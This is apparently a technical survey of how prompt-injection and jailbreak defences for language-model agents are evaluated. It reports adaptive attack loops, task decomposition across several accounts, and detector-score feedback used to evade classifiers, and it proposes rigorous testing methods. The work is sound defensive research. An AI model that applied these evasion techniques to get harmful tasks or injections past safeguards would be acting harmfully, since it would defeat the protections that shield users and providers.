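Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks came in pieces, they refused at least one piece in 5.5% to 16.6% of cases. The share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Most of the remaining failures were practical errors, such as using a service incorrectly, so more capable agents might complete more tasks.

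Kothamasu and colleagues cite a proposal by Brown and colleagues to keep each user's last k requests and check whether they add up to something harmful. This would extend detection from a single conversation to an account. An attacker could respond by opening several accounts or by dividing the work among different companies' models, in which case no provider would receive all the pieces.

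## Attackers assumed not to adapt (challenged in 2025 and 2026)

An attacker who spreads a task over several accounts is reacting to how providers monitor their users. Many published evaluations are static tests, in which the attacker cannot react to the defence. A low attack success rate on these tests is reassuring only if attackers will not change their methods. Several groups tested that assumption in 2025 and 2026 by letting the attacker adapt.

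### How a fixed test repeats a defence's assumptions

Suppose a detector misses a share m₁ of the attacks inside its assumed set A(x) and a share m₂ of those outside it. If a share q of all attacks fall outside the set, the detector misses

(1 − q) · m₁ + q · m₂

In a fixed test, q is often close to zero because the people who compile the test and those who build the detector draw on the same published attacks. If, for illustration, m₁ is 1% and m₂ is 80%, such a test shows a miss rate of about 1%, which is a fair estimate of m₁ but gives no information about m₂. An attacker who finds out what gets through can push q towards 1 and the miss rate towards 80%.

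*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for comparing defences against prompt injection. On two older benchmarks, no attack succeeded against a model protected by PIGuard or Meta's Prompt Guard. On a new set of tasks, fixed attacks succeeded 22% to 30% of the time against these detectors. An attack that could adapt succeeded 92% of the time against Prompt Guard and 79% against PIGuard.

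A fixed test can also make a defence look effective when the model itself resisted the attacks. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks that comes with ready-made injections. The standard injection template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any detector placed in front of that model would have scored perfectly. An adaptive attack on the undefended model succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

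### The loop of an adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose: write some candidate texts.
2. Score: send them to the defended system and rate the results.
3. Select: keep the most promising ones.
4. Update: use them to change how the next candidates are written.

GCG applies this loop to single tokens, while other attacks work on whole sentences. A language model can rewrite the best earlier attempts, or be trained with rewards for success to write better attacks. People follow the same loop when they revise a prompt after a refusal. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend these other methods because gradient-based attacks like GCG are still unreliable on text.

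Scoring attempts is the hardest part of the search. If the only feedback is whether an attempt worked, nearly all early attempts get the same score and the search is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore also supplied the model's replies and a second model's rating from 1 to 10. When the target had a detector, they added its confidence score. If that score drops from 0.99 to 0.95, the detector still blocks the text, but the drop shows that the attempt came closer to getting through.

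A flawed score can also mislead the researchers. In one test, the attacking model learnt to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but gave no information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to rule out such successes.

### Eight defences for agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences. Three were detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, a language model asked for a yes-or-no verdict, and a perplexity filter. Four changed the input by adding a warning, putting marks around the retrieved text, repeating the user's request after it, or paraphrasing it. The last trained the model further on examples of resisted attacks.

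The tests used 100 injections that tried to make an agent do something harmful or steal data. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B and the other on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and two of the defences did not apply to the Llama agent. The attacker added optimised tokens to each injection, using GCG for most defences and the left-to-right version of AutoDAN for the perplexity filter. Against the other two detectors, the attacker also optimised the tokens to lower the chance of being flagged. The attack succeeded more than half the time in all 14 combinations of agent and defence.

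Without a defence, plain injections with no added tokens had worked 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and only 9% on the Llama agent. The defences did not make the Llama agent weaker; optimised tokens strengthen an injection with or without a defence. Comparing the adaptive results with the plain injections therefore exaggerates the effect of adaptation. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues also report a better comparison, between tokens optimised with the defence in place and tokens optimised without it.

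| Defence | Agent | Success, optimised without the defence | Success, optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama | 8% | 54% |

ProtectAI's classifier caught 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

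This attacker had a lot of help, including the weights of the agents and detectors and the exact prompts. The models were small and already old. Zhan and colleagues attacked each defence separately and suggest that combinations might be stronger.

### Twelve defences and a contest

Nasr and colleagues released their larger study in October 2025, and it appeared at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences of four kinds: special prompts, training, detectors, and secret checks such as DataSentinel and MELON. Their framework covers attackers who have the model's internals, those who receive its output probabilities, and those who see only its final output, and it does not deliberately limit their computing power. They used gradients against only one defence.

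Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, rose from a reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed in every case. Spotlighting marks off part of the prompt to help the model tell the user's instructions from retrieved text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Both failed at least 95% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant.

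The table shows the four detectors' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks the assistant completed.

| Detector | Success, fixed template | Success, adaptive search | Median attempts before first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
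| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Google Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The jump from the second column to the third is just as large with no detector, so it doesn't measure how badly a detector failed. Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly stopped even the fixed template. PIGuard did best against both attacks, but it cut the number of tasks the assistant completed by almost half. It may lose some of its advantage if a developer tunes it to interfere less.

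Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Together, they beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, at least one person succeeded each time, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares the combined results of hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

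### Further tests in 2026

Geng and colleagues used a much simpler attacker than Nasr and colleagues did. A language model with 4 billion parameters and no access to the defence's internals rewrote each injection in several styles. It then revised the ones that failed, based on whether the defence had caught them or the target had ignored them. The table gives averages over 13 sets of tasks, with another copy of the same model as the target.

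| Defence | Success, two fixed attacks | Success, adaptive attack | Task score with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% / 56% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 4% / 11% | 86% | 74% |
| PromptArmor | 58% / 50% | 92% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 25% / 30% | 92% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 22% / 27% | 79% | 72% |
| DataFilter | 22% / 37% | 58% | 63% |
| DataSentinel | 12% / 26% | 45% | 55% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% / 4% | 21% | 58% |
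| Attention Tracker | 0% / 0% | 1% | 15% |

PISanitizer, which tries to remove injections from the text, was among the weakest defences under the adaptive attack. A developer choosing from the results against fixed attacks would probably pick it, since it does not reduce the task score. Attention Tracker stopped nearly everything, including most of the ordinary work. DataSentinel's 45% is also partly due to false alarms, since it blocked most of the long harmless documents in several of the task sets. SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections, is the only defence in the table that kept the adaptive attack's success rate fairly low and still completed a reasonable amount of the ordinary work.

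*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on another small model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen as vulnerable, so some of the difference may come from the choice of cases. The paper's own defence, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's task, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%.

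Large commercial models also do worse when the attacker gets more than one attempt. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested language models against attacks from other language models in 21 scenarios. The first message succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, but within 15 rounds the rate reached 8.3% to 19.0%, depending on the defending model. Repetition alone could explain much of this increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once in about 14% of cases. Isolating the effect of adaptation would require a comparison with 15 unrelated attempts. The defending models kept no memory between rounds, so they could not use earlier attempts to recognise a persistent attacker.

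The same weakness appears in agents that read screenshots. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested web-browsing agents against pop-ups whose visible text looked routine. The defences included detectors, guards that check each proposed action, and warnings in the prompt. Attacks given up to ten rounds of feedback got the agent to complete the attacker's final action about 92% of the time, averaged over the defences tested.

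### AttriGuard

The most encouraging result for a defence that still lets the agent read untrusted text comes from He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*. (This is a different He from the one who led the Qwen3-4B study.) Their system doesn't try to judge whether a text looks like an attack. It tests whether the text caused the agent's next action:

1. The agent reads the retrieved text and proposes a tool call, such as sending an email.
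2. A second model rewrites the text to keep its information but weaken anything that directs the agent.
3. The agent repeats the step with the rewritten text and the same history.
4. If it proposes much the same call again, the system allows it. If not, the system blocks the call.

Unlike MELON, AttriGuard keeps the user's request in both runs, so an injection gains nothing by taking effect only alongside that request.

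He et al. adapted the search used by Nasr et al., gave it a description of the defence and feedback from the defence, and allowed it 200 attempts in each of 61 scenarios.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| MELON | 82.0% | not tested |
| Meta SecAlign | not tested | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |

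The last row represents four and six successes. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals extend to about 16% and 20%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes against AttriGuard, while the success rate against MELON rose to 90%. The search was evidently strong enough to break other defences, but AttriGuard's designers ran the test themselves, and no contest like Nasr and colleagues' has yet had human attackers try to break it.

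All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent may reasonably visit a site for more information, so a mild hint was enough, and the rewriting step had little to weaken. AttriGuard therefore assumes that an attacker wants something the user's task would not plausibly include. The attack success rate depends on how many plausible aims a benchmark contains, and could be much higher in a test with more of them.

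From the start, He and colleagues exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a biased review. They also exclude tasks in which the user hands the decision over completely, such as asking the agent to carry out everything on a to-do list that an attacker can edit. With the system, tasks on Gemini took 32 seconds on average, compared with 11 without a defence.

### Whether a breakable defence is worth having

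Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not robust if any version of the adaptive loop defeats it. They ask whether a determined attacker can break the defence, regardless of how long it takes. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computation on a cluster of processors is far less secure than cryptography, where an attack needs more computation than anyone can supply. Security researchers usually reason this way because thousands of people can copy an attack once one person finds it.

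The opposing argument is based on the attackers a system is likely to face. He et al. consider it unlikely that a real attacker would know the user's exact task and watch the defence respond. Their "realistic" attacker knows neither the agent nor the defence, and has to write text that works on many systems. Meta similarly argues that Prompt Guard stops people who reuse common phrases. Nasr et al. concede part of this, calling detectors a "useful—but limited" component that can block unsophisticated attacks.

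Both sides can be right about the same detector because they test it against different attacks. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 injections, of which 990 use the fixed template and ten come from an adaptive search. Based on the Gemini 2.5 Pro figures, about 307 would succeed with no defence and about seven with PIGuard. If all 1,000 came from adaptive searches, PIGuard would reduce the successes only from 1,000 to about 710. Neither side's experiments measure the real mix of attacks.

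The practical case also depends on the detector. Prompt Guard stopped so few of the fixed attacks that the first mixture would still produce about 267 successful attacks. The claim that a detector stops unskilled attackers needs its own test, and some detectors fail it.

Researchers can also measure how much more effort an attack takes when a detector is in place. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, detectors raised the median number of attempts before a success from 13 to between 21 and 46. These figures leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the effect somewhat, but a few dozen automated attempts are still easy to make. Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, so the assumption of unlimited computing power mattered less than it might seem. A defence can make attackers need far more attempts. People attacking Anthropic's production classifiers found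 only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, although their task was harder.

The contest results don't show that detectors made attacks harder for people. For five of six models, a higher share of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard in place than in the matching challenge without it. On one Gemini model, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector can hardly help an attacker, so the difference is probably due to who took part and how they were scored. Participants earned more for shorter attacks and kept submitting after their first success, which distorts the success rate.

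Feedback matters more to an attacker than computing power. A company can hide its detector's score, limit repeated attempts and close accounts that trigger many flags. The attackers in these studies faced none of these measures. The measures protect less when the detector is public, because anyone can download Prompt Guard, PIGuard or ProtectAI's classifier and practise on it in private. Zhang and colleagues also found that pop-ups optimised against one web agent worked unchanged on others. The people in the contest succeeded without any detector scores.

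Combining defences may help more than using any one alone. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a model's system prompt, making ten attempts per round. Five defences that relied on a model each failed within 277 rounds when used alone. A filter on the user's input failed first, after 39 rounds. When the researchers used all five together, 23 of 5,000 attempts extracted fragments of the prompt, but the scoring detected no secrets in them. However, Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors. Detectors trained on similar attacks are likely to miss the same texts, so stacking them may add less than combining different kinds of defence.

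The harm a single success could do also matters. Stopping most spam is useful even if some gets through, but stopping most attacks is much less reassuring if one success could help someone make a weapon. For harms of that size, the adaptive success rate is the more relevant figure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes making testing and auditing part of AI legislation.

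### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

Some designs limit what an injection can do if it fools a model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes CaMeL as using two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts information from untrusted text but cannot give instructions to the first. An ordinary program carries out the plan and calls the tools.

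If a user asks for a summary of her two latest emails, the plan is to fetch them, summarise them and show her the result. A planted line telling the assistant to send a message, however it is worded, has no effect on the plan, which has no step for sending anything.

Separation alone does not stop an attacker from changing the details of a legitimate step. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in her meeting notes, and an attacker has changed the address. The plan is correct, but the report goes to the wrong person. CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. Here it could block the assistant from sending a private report to an address that came from an untrusted document.

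Nasr et al. left CaMeL and similar systems out of their study because in most of their scenarios the plan did not depend on the injected text, so the attack was bound to fail. They add that such designs suit a limited range of tasks. In tests by He et al., CaMeL stopped every fixed attack, but on Gemini the assistant completed 38% of user tasks, compared with 58% without a defence, and took 165 seconds per task instead of 11. With IPIGuard, a looser design that lets the assistant use extra tools for reading, it completed 74%, but between 2% and 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded.

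CaMeL avoids assumptions about an attack's wording but makes others. The user's request must be trustworthy and specific enough to plan from, and it isn't specific enough when the next step depends on what an email says. Someone must write policies that forbid harmful calls and permit useful ones. The labels must stay accurate as the program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans use a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to prove where information can flow. A false statement in an email can still produce a false summary, since that requires no forbidden action.

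### Checks on the output

Another option is to check the system's output. In Deep and colleagues' experiments, the only defence that never failed was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. It held through 15,000 attacks, half of them with the other defences also in place. The filter works the same way whatever led the model to reveal a secret. Deep and colleagues conclude that developers should enforce security in code instead of relying on the model, and they recommend testing that enforcement with their own company's tool.

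The filter and the test both rely on the assumption that a leak will appear word for word. To count leaks, the researchers searched each reply for the exact secrets, the name of the assistant's persona, and runs of at least seven consecutive words from the prompt. A reply that gave a secret in code could pass the filter and would not be counted as a leak. The result of zero in 15,000 therefore covers only secrets that the model repeats exactly.

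## Stating the assumptions and testing them

Deep and colleagues' output filter depends on a short condition, and any reader can think of a way to test it. Most input defences depend on several conditions that their designers never wrote down. Erase-and-check is an exception because each of its modes specifies exactly what an attacker may add. Developers can define the scope of a defence just as explicitly without a proof, and then test whether attacks inside that scope fail.

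Published guidance and earlier experiments support many of the steps below. The ten headings of the written statement, the tests of paired properties, the search confined to one property and the order of the steps are this report's own synthesis, so nobody has yet tried the whole procedure.

### Published guidance

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is written for people who defend image classifiers, but most of its advice also applies to text. It treats the threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, as part of the defence, because a scientific claim must be one that an experiment could contradict. "Our detector stops prompt injection" is a poor claim by this standard. A single miss refutes it if it means every injection, but no result can refute it if it means most injections of some unspecified kind.

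A stated scope also limits what counts as a successful attack. Someone who evades a defence with an input its designers excluded has learnt something useful but, in Carlini and colleagues' terms, has not broken the defence. By this standard, SlotGCG did not break erase-and-check's suffix certificate, because the certificate does not cover scattered tokens. The rule is fair to designers, but it gives them a reason to exclude every attack they cannot stop. Carlini and colleagues partly address this by saying that designers of a defence meant for security should assume an attacker who resembles a real one.

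Designers are also expected to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A designer may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A new random number generated for each input qualifies, but a detector's weights arguably do not, because replacing them means training a new detector.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists what an attacker of a generative model may control: its training data, its parameters, the queries it receives, or the outside resources it reads. Someone who plants an injection in an email controls a resource, while someone attempting a jailbreak has query access. Query access is more useful when the service returns probabilities or several answers. Vassilev and colleagues add that how well a defence works depends partly on attacks nobody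 has foreseen, so the researchers who propose it should try to break it themselves. They concede that this is slow and difficult, so evaluations are often less rigorous.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for companies that develop the most capable models. A company states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. In the first step, the company turns its usage rules into requirements, so a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. It also states which attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes. The Institute wants outsiders either to gather the evidence or to assess it. The principles concern misuse by users, but nothing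 in the five steps rules out using them for prompt injection.

### A written statement for one detector

Suppose a company has built a small classifier that screens emails before an assistant reads them. The attacker wants the assistant to do something the user did not request, such as forwarding a message. The company sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 1% of harmless emails, and it makes two claims:

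- The detector misses at most 5% of the injections covered below, if the attacker does not adapt to it.
- An attacker who adapts within the stated budget gets a working version past the detector for at most 20% of payloads.

| Property | Covered by the claims | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Payloads in readable prose | Gibberish, which a separate perplexity filter screens |
| Position | One block anywhere in the body of the email | Subject lines, attachments and scattered payloads |
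| Length | Payloads of up to 100 tokens, in emails of any length | Longer payloads |
| Fragility | No assumption, because the detector does not alter the text | None |
| Language and characters | English, including text with look-alike or invisible characters | Other languages and encoded text |
| Wording | Any instruction to the assistant, hostile or polite | False statements that contain no instruction |
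| Detection unit | Windows of 512 tokens, each sharing 128 tokens with the next | Payloads divided between emails |
| Attacker's knowledge | The attacker has a copy of the detector | The attacker knows the user's exact request |
| Attacker's feedback | Scores from the copy, and whether the real assistant acted | The real assistant's reasoning |
| Attacker's budget | 1,000 attempts on the copy for each payload | More attempts, or a model trained to write attacks |

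Some mistakes can be found before any testing, such as a mismatch between the assumed payload length and the detection unit. Neighbouring windows share 128 tokens, so a 100-token payload always fits entirely within at least one window. If the windows did not overlap, about 19% of such payloads would straddle a boundary when placed at random in a long email. The company would then have to measure how well the detector recognises part of an instruction.

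The right-hand column is as useful to a customer as the middle one. For example, a firm whose staff receive emails in Spanish can see from it that they need another defence. The row on fragility is empty here, but for SmoothLLM it would be the most important. It would give the number of characters that must change before an attack fails, and the model on which this was measured.

A real statement of this kind accompanies prompt-shield, an open-source library of detectors. Munirathinam (2026) assumes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that attackers have the library's source code, thresholds and published test results, but not the information each installation builds up in use, such as a record of suspicious messages from one source. Attackers may paraphrase, add filler, disguise characters or split a payload over several turns, but tampering with a model's training is out of scope. This statement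 covers much more than the invented company's, so more tests would be needed to support it.

### Freezing the settings

A developer who can adjust a detector after seeing the results can usually make it look good, so the threshold, window size and character clean-up have to stay fixed throughout testing. Biswas kept the thresholds of three detectors fixed, and cites an evaluation of a system called Gate AI that also used a single threshold, set to give few false positives, on every dataset.

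A summary score such as AUC can hide a badly placed threshold. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study by several of PromptLocate's designers, tested Attention Tracker, which looks for signs of an injection in how a model distributes its attention. The detector's AUC was 1.00 on both benchmarks, meaning that it rated practically every injected text as more suspicious than every clean one. Yet on one benchmark it missed 69% of the injections while flagging no clean texts. A threshold that separated the two groups existed, but nobody could have found it without the benchmark's answers. On the other benchmark, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.92 but wrongly flagged 89% of clean texts. Jia and colleagues conclude that developers should always report both error rates, not just the AUC.

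If the detector is a language model, its prompt is a setting too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gave one model four prompts for judging whether a text was an attack. The model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the prompt. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts, so choosing between the prompts after testing amounts to choosing a threshold after testing.

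The model behind the detector can also change during a test. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update closed models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce. Recording the model version helps if the provider offers one. Otherwise, a developer can rerun the first tests at the end and check that the results match.

### Checking that an altered attack still works

An altered attack may get past a detector only because the alteration stopped it from working as an attack. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), counts an attack as successful only if it passes the guardrail and the model then produces harmful content. It reports the share of attacks that pass the guardrail separately from the share that succeed.

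Such figures can differ widely. In an invented example, a tester rewrites 100 injections, and 60 of them pass the detector. Only 15 of the 100 still work on the assistant when there is no detector, and 10 of those 15 are among the 60 that passed.

- Share that passed the detector: 60%
- Share that passed and worked: 10%
- Share of working attacks that passed: 10 out of 15, or about 67%

The 60% is based mostly on duds. The 10% depends on both the detector's performance and the assistant's own resistance, so it would rise if the company switched to a more obedient model. Only the 67% measures how the detector handles working attacks, and with 15 of them it is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 88%. Because many payloads turn out to be duds, the tester needs to start with many more payloads than the number of working attacks required.

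So testers also have to run each altered text on the unguarded assistant, preferably several times because the assistant's behaviour varies. Carlini and colleagues recommend a check of this type. When Jia and colleagues optimised injections to evade Attention Tracker, every one that got past it also made the model give the attacker's answer. But an altered injection isn't guaranteed to work, and Biswas found that rewriting injections as ordinary prose made them less effective.

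*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues similarly that, for whole models, publishing results only with safeguards or only without them can be misleading.

An evaluation also needs a way to decide whether an attack worked. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the defence and the evaluation use the same language model as a judge. The defence blocks every answer the judge considers harmful, so it gets a perfect score by definition, even where the judge is wrong. The email assistant's evaluation can easily avoid this problem, because software can check whether the assistant forwarded the message.

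### One property at a time, then pairs

To test a single row of the statement, the tester keeps the payload's aim fixed and changes one property in steps. To test position, for example, the tester could put the same instruction at the start of an email, one third and two thirds of the way through, and at the end. Because every payload appears in every position, the tester can count how many the detector catches in one place and misses in another. Biswas ran a small test of this kind by varying wording and placement separately.

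Some properties are hard to isolate. Translating text into Thai also changes the number of tokens, and making an instruction politer usually makes it longer. The tester can measure these side effects and add a control. Biswas, for example, surrounded instructions with meaningless padding to see whether length alone lowered the score.

The levels of the language and character property can come from Vassilev and colleagues, who group disguises into encodings of the whole text, changes to characters, changes to words such as swapping in synonyms, and changes to the whole prompt such as translation. The invented company claims to handle only some of these, but it should still test the others, if only to find out how quickly the detector fails beyond its stated scope.

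Testing properties one at a time can miss attacks that need two changes at once. Lee and colleagues found that fragmented injections worked only when surrounded by filler, and that filler did not help injections that were left whole. A tester who tried each change separately would have concluded that both helped the defender.

Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five properties at four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and with 20 payloads in each the tester would need 20,480 texts. A standard technique from experimental design covers every pair of settings with far fewer. It is easiest to see with three properties at two levels, where four tests replace eight:

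| Test | Position | Language | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | English | Hostile |
| 2 | Start | Spanish | Polite |
| 3 | End | English | Polite |
| 4 | End | Spanish | Hostile |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their settings. With five properties at four levels, any two properties have 16 combinations, so at least 16 tests are needed. There are ten ways to pick two of the five properties, which makes 160 pairs of settings, and each test covers ten of them. Sixteen well-chosen tests can therefore cover every pair exactly once, using 320 texts instead of 20,480.

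The tester gives up coverage of larger combinations. There are 640 ways to set three of the five properties, and the 16 tests include only 160 of them, so an attack that depends on three particular settings would have a three in four chance of being missed. When a test reveals a weakness, the tester still has to find the cause by changing the properties back one at a time. Adding a sixth property with four levels would require more than 16 tests.

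### What zero misses prove

Suppose the detector catches everything in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the n trials are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no misses, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. Supporting the company's claim of at most 5% with the same confidence takes only 59 trials without a miss. In the paired tests, each pair of settings occurs in one test with 20 payloads, so if none are missed, the tester can be 95% confident only that the miss rate for that pair is below about 14%.

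By the same calculation, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts against a detector with a 1% miss rate has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. A test with no misses in 300 trials therefore cannot rule out that an attacker with 300 tries would probably succeed.

Testers can also easily overestimate how independent their trials are. If a tester generates 300 texts from ten templates, and texts from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and the limit for ten trials is 26%.

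Above all, the result holds only for the kind of text tested. StruQ and SecAlign, a forerunner of Meta SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. In the original evaluations, GCG's success rate was 4% against StruQ and zero against SecAlign, but according to Jia and colleagues, these figures came mainly from one planted instruction, which told the model to print a particular word. When they used varied instructions on two benchmarks, GCG scored 0.80 and 0.88 out of 1 against StruQ and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign, without being adapted to either defence. They ran GCG on only 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other, but the differences from the original results are far too large for the small samples to explain.

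Carlini and colleagues give a starker example of how little random testing shows about a system's resistance to an attacker who searches for failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### Leaving out a dataset or a family of attacks

A detector can do well on new examples because it recognises the dataset they came from. Fomin measured this in linear probes of a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Usually, the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

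| Model supplying the activations | AUC, usual procedure | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With an AUC of 0.996, a harmless prompt outscores an attack in about four of every 1,000 random pairs, compared with 88 when the AUC is 0.912. These figures may exaggerate the drop slightly, because Fomin pooled the scores of separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%. In another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The usual procedure is therefore sometimes nearly right, but a developer has to run the longer test to find out when.

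Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a detector can label their prompts correctly by learning to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset from features of the activations was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim to have proved that such shortcuts cause the whole drop, since removing 14 of the suspicious features hardly changed the results. Seven standard techniques for making a classifier less dependent on its sources also failed to close the gap.

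Results for a single dataset also varied between models. Probes using Llama's activations caught 98.9% of one collection of injections aimed at agents, while probes using the smaller Qwen model's activations caught none. A company therefore can't infer much from a good average about how well a probe would work on its own emails.

Leaving out a dataset is not always enough, because another dataset may contain the same attacks. A stricter test removes a whole family of attacks from all the training data. The email company could remove every injection that poses as a message from the assistant's developer, retrain the detector, and count how many of those injections it catches. Fomin warns that the method understates the problem when the datasets were created by similar procedures, and that it does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

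Munirathinam reports a more severe failure, though in a much smaller test. One of prompt-shield's detectors looks for abrupt changes in writing style. It had a perfect F1 score on the project's own synthetic benchmark but scored zero on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections. Combined with two of the library's other methods, it caught 22 of the 30. The published scores imply that the combination also flagged two of the 20 harmless documents, a false-positive rate of 10%.

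### Searching within one property, then everywhere

All the tests so far use texts that the tester prepared in advance. The next step is to run the adaptive attack loop, at first varying only one property. In a search over position, the attacker may move the payload around the email but may not reword it. In a search over wording, the attacker may reword the payload but must keep its position, language and maximum length. If the detector fails, the developer knows which assumption was responsible. Rando and colleagues give a related reason for studying well-defined sub-problems, which is that researchers can measure progress on them.

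Jia and colleagues did something similar with Attention Tracker. Their injections consisted of a linking passage, an instruction and some data for the instruction to work on. When the search could alter only the linking passage, the detector missed 66% of the injections on the easier benchmark. When the search could also alter the instruction, the detector missed 96%, and letting it alter the data as well made no further difference. Jia and colleagues think the detector no longer recognised the altered instructions as instructions. On the harder benchmark, the detector missed every injection even when the search could alter only the linking passage.

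An unrestricted search comes last. It can make every change that the restricted searches can, so it should succeed at least as often. If it does worse, the search is flawed. Carlini and colleagues recommend several similar checks. A larger allowance for the attacker should raise the success rate, doubling the number of steps should eventually make no difference, and an attack designed for the defence should beat one that ignores it. Two of the three attacks in Google's Gemini 2.0 tests failed the last check, so their results suggest a problem with the search and are not evidence that the perplexity filter works.

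How testers combine the results of different searches also affects the success rate they report. Suppose one search gets 40 of 100 payloads past the detector, and another gets a different 40 past. Each search has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who runs both succeeds with 80 payloads. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a case as a failure of the defence if any attack succeeds on it.

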